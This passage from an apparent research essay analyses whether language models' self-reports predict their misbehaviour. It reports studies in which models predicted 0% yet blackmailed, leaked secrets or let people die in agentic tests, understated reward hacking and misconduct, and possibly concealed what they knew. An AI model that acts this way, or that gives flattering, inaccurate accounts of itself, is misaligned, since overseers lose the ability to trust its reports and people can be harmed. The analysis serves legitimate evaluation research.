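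Some of the improvement in signed bias comes from tests canceling each other out. With only a description, the overstatement on reward hacking offsets understatement elsewhere. On the other five harmful tests, the answers about AI in general were still 14 points too low on average, compared with 26 points for the answers about "you". The average size of the bias across all nine tests, ignoring its direction, was 16 points for AI in general and 20 for "you", so by this measure asking about AI in general removes about a fifth of the bias.

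When an evaluator has to ask a model, Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI in general and showing the exact items, which they call the best-calibrated form of question they found. Its low signed bias supports the recommendation, but its absolute error doesn't. If the evaluator wants to know how many harmful acts to expect across a wide mix of situations, low signed bias is useful because errors in opposite directions cancel. If she wants to know whether one particular use is safe, the size of the error matters, and asking about AI in general instead of the model itself doesn't help. If nobody has tested the behavior, she also can't tell whether the answer will be far too high, as on reward hacking, or far too low, as on PropensityBench.

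They also suggest relying on the measured behavior of a closely comparable model. The last row of the table gives this some support, but it averages many models, so it doesn't show how well a single one would do. This approach also works only if someone has measured the behavior in that other model.

The warning against taking "I would not" as reassurance has the strongest support. In the agentic misalignment test, models could read the full scenario, including the emails, before predicting whether they would blackmail someone, leak secrets or let someone die. They nearly always answered 0%. On average, they did these things at a rate 33 percentage points higher than they predicted, and the rate reached 85% in some of the scenarios where a person's life was at stake.

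### Stating a policy or estimating a frequency

The gap may also arise because models tended to state a policy about themselves, such as "I would not", but to estimate a frequency for AI in general. Both questions asked for a number of cases out of 100.

People, too, sometimes state an intention when asked for a prediction. An employee asked how often she will be late next year may say "never", meaning that she intends to be on time. If she is asked how often employees are late, she makes an estimate. Her "never" is a poor forecast, but she isn't necessarily trying to look good.

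The airline hand-offs are some evidence that policies explain part of the gap. Passing a customer on to a human is not clearly bad, and Blandfort and Pawar don't count it as harmful. Hand-offs tend to go with fewer violations of the airline's rules. Yet the answers about "you" were 27 points below those about AI in general, the second-largest gap on any test. Flattery could explain this if models treat a hand-off as a failure to do the job, but a policy of handling requests themselves would explain it just as well.

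The result for exam accuracy fits both accounts, since a model that states a policy of answering correctly will also give a high figure. Blandfort and Pawar point out that the shift disappears on DiscrimEval, where neither a high nor a low score is flattering. But signed bias is a poor measure of flattery there, because DiscrimEval measures differences in treatment between groups, which can be positive or negative. If a model favors one group by 10 points and disfavors another by 10, but reports treating everyone alike, both errors are flattering, yet they cancel out to a signed bias of zero.

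On PropensityBench, models also flatly denied misconduct when asked about any other model by name. Self-flattery doesn't explain a denial made on a competitor's behalf. The model may be stating a rule it assumes holds for any particular assistant, or its answers may be too favorable to other models as well as to itself.

Rewording the question did little to turn denials into useful estimates. When Blandfort and Pawar removed "you" from the description but still asked about "you" at the end, 75% of the answers were exactly 0, compared with 54% when the final question was about a typical AI assistant. They also tried a slang version that said models do this sort of thing all the time. On PropensityBench, that version produced informative answers from Llama 4 Maverick but not from the other models tested. Across all these variants, moving answers away from 0 lowered their correlation with the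 models' behavior.

### Could models sincerely believe that other AIs are worse?

A model might give a lower figure for itself than for other AIs because it expects them to behave worse. The guessing game in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* makes this conceivable, since most of the models that treated their opponents differently seemed to expect slightly better reasoning from AIs "like you". Flattery is a less natural explanation there because the models were guessing in a game, not describing themselves. But the game was about reasoning, and a model could believe that other AIs reason less well without believing that they lie more.

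Models could sincerely believe this about misconduct, but most of them would probably be wrong, because the models in a group can't all behave better than the group's average. The gap could be justified if "capable AI agents in general" includes systems worse than the ones in the study. But then the self-reports should match the models' behavior, and they were 19 points too low.

The simplest of several experiments that could help separate flattery, policy and belief would ask about habits that are neither good nor bad, such as how often a model uses a bulleted list. For such habits, flattery should produce no gap between answers about "you" and answers about AI in general, while a tendency to state policies should still produce many answers of 0 or 100 about "you".

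A researcher could also ask separately for a policy and a frequency, both for the model itself and for a similar AI. Since "out of 100" wasn't enough to get a frequency, she might ask the model to predict how many cases a reviewer would count in a log of 100 conversations. If the gap between the two subjects disappeared once both answers were frequencies, most of it would have come from the change in what was asked.

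Telling a model that it is a different model would test whether the flattering bias is tied to the word "you". *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models favor whichever model they identify as, and presents that identification as a cause of the preference. A researcher could tell Model A that it is Model B, then ask about "you" and about each model by name. The answers should now favor B if the bias is tied to "you", but still favor A if it comes from a belief about how A behaves. Instructing a model to be fair is less promising. In six repetitions of one of the self-preference studies, telling the model to be "neutral and unbiased" left the preference unchanged five times and reduced it slightly once.

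### When a model answers as a human respondent

There is independent evidence that third-person wording can change the level of an answer, but it comes from models that were simulating people. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, studied *silicon sampling*, in which a language model answers a survey as thousands of invented respondents. They gave each respondent a profile of eight attributes, such as age, race and party, drawn from the 2020 American National Election Studies, and compared the simulated answers with those of 5,441 real respondents.

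One question asked whether the government should spend more, less or the same to help people pay for health insurance. The researchers labeled "increase" the socially desirable answer. GPT-4.1-mini's invented respondents chose it about 20 percentage points more often than real respondents did. The researchers call this difference the *desirability gap*. For questions with an ordered scale, they calculate it as the difference between the two groups' average answers, divided by the length of the scale.

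In the third-person version, the model had to say what "this respondent" would think. Chapala and colleagues tested this change by itself on nine questions that had a desirable answer. The table shows the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction:

| Model | Gap with the original wording | Change with third-person wording | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.314 | −0.064 | −0.122 to −0.006 |
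| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.178 | +0.029 | −0.089 to +0.148 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.198 | −0.043 | −0.082 to −0.004 |

The wording removed about a fifth of the gap for two models. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average gap grew slightly, but the interval is too wide to tell whether the wording narrowed or widened it. The results also varied by question. On the health insurance question, GPT-4.1-mini's gap grew by 3.5 points.

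Some of the narrowing came from more desirable answers, because with the original wording Llama-3.1-8B's respondents chose the desirable answer too rarely on climate change and gun regulation. The desirable answer was the more left-leaning one on every question, so the gap may partly reflect a political lean.

A promise that nobody would judge the answers widened GPT-4.1-mini's average gap by 0.065 (interval 0.016 to 0.115). Chapala and colleagues suggest that asking for sincerity may draw attention to the evaluation, but they did not test this.

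This experiment differs from asking a model about "a similar AI" because "you" and "this respondent" refer to the same invented person. The correct answer is the same for both wordings, so a belief that others behave worse can't explain the shift. That makes the experiment a cleaner test of wording, but it doesn't show whether the model's answers describe the model. It also compares those answers with what people reported about themselves in a survey. Those people may have adjusted their answers to look good, and a model with a gap of zero would reproduce any such bias.

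The researchers propose three explanations for the effect, which the experiment can't distinguish. The third-person wording may make the question feel less like an evaluation, it may reduce the model's tendency to agree with the user, or it may lead the model to predict how a population would answer instead of playing a role. The third explanation resembles the change from a policy to a frequency.

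### Why the gap doesn't measure what a model hides

It is tempting to treat the answer about AI in general as the truth and the lower answer about "you" as the truth minus whatever the model is hiding. Let *t* be the rate a model would report for itself without flattery, *f* the amount by which flattery lowers it, and *g* the model's estimate for AI in general. The gap between its two answers is then

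(*t* − *f*) − *g* = (*t* − *g*) − *f*.

The gap equals the flattery only if *t* and *g* are the same, meaning that without the flattery the model would report the same rate for itself as for other AIs. A change from a frequency to a policy would alter the gap further. Even *f* measures hidden knowledge only if *t* is something the model knows about itself rather than a guess.

An evaluator who used the gap to decide which self-reports to distrust would have chosen the wrong test. With only a description, the gap was about 32 points on reward hacking, where self-reports were 2 points too low on average, but only 6 points on PropensityBench, where they were 42 points too low.

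Adding a fixed correction to every self-report would not work either, because it would leave the models' ranking unchanged, and that ranking may be wrong. Across the 24 models that Andric tested for altruism, the correlation between self-ratings and choices was only 0.36, which was not statistically significant.

Blandfort and Pawar looked for hidden information more directly with a *list experiment*, a survey method for sensitive questions. Respondents see a list of behaviors and say only how many apply to them. Some lists include the sensitive behavior and others leave it out, so the difference between the average counts estimates its rate without anyone having to admit to it. They tried this with the six smaller models on four tests, and the correlation between the estimates and the models' behavior was 0.00 (interval −0.09 to 0.10). If the models had accurate figures and withheld them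 only to avoid an admission, we would expect the method to recover some of them. The method could also have failed because the models didn't treat the count as a safer way to answer.

One result does look like withheld information. A *randomized-response* test gives the respondent a deniable way to avoid a direct answer. In one such test, the pattern of one model's answers about sycophancy had a correlation of 0.47 with its behavior, once the researchers had learned from other conditions which way to read the pattern. The correlation came from how often the model took the evasive option, not from what it admitted. The method did not work for any other model.

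Blandfort and Pawar also note that other models' self-reports are too low by almost the same amount as a model's own, for example by 32 points for both on PropensityBench. They conclude that each model gives a figure the others would have given. I don't think the comparison supports this, because every model's answers enter both averages, so the two biases would nearly match even if the models answered very differently.

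The earlier comparison of the gap with model-specific behavior is more useful. If the gap measured concealment, it should be widest in the situations where a model misbehaves more than other models do, because there is more misbehavior to conceal. Blandfort and Pawar found almost no relationship between the size of the gap and how much more a model misbehaves than others.
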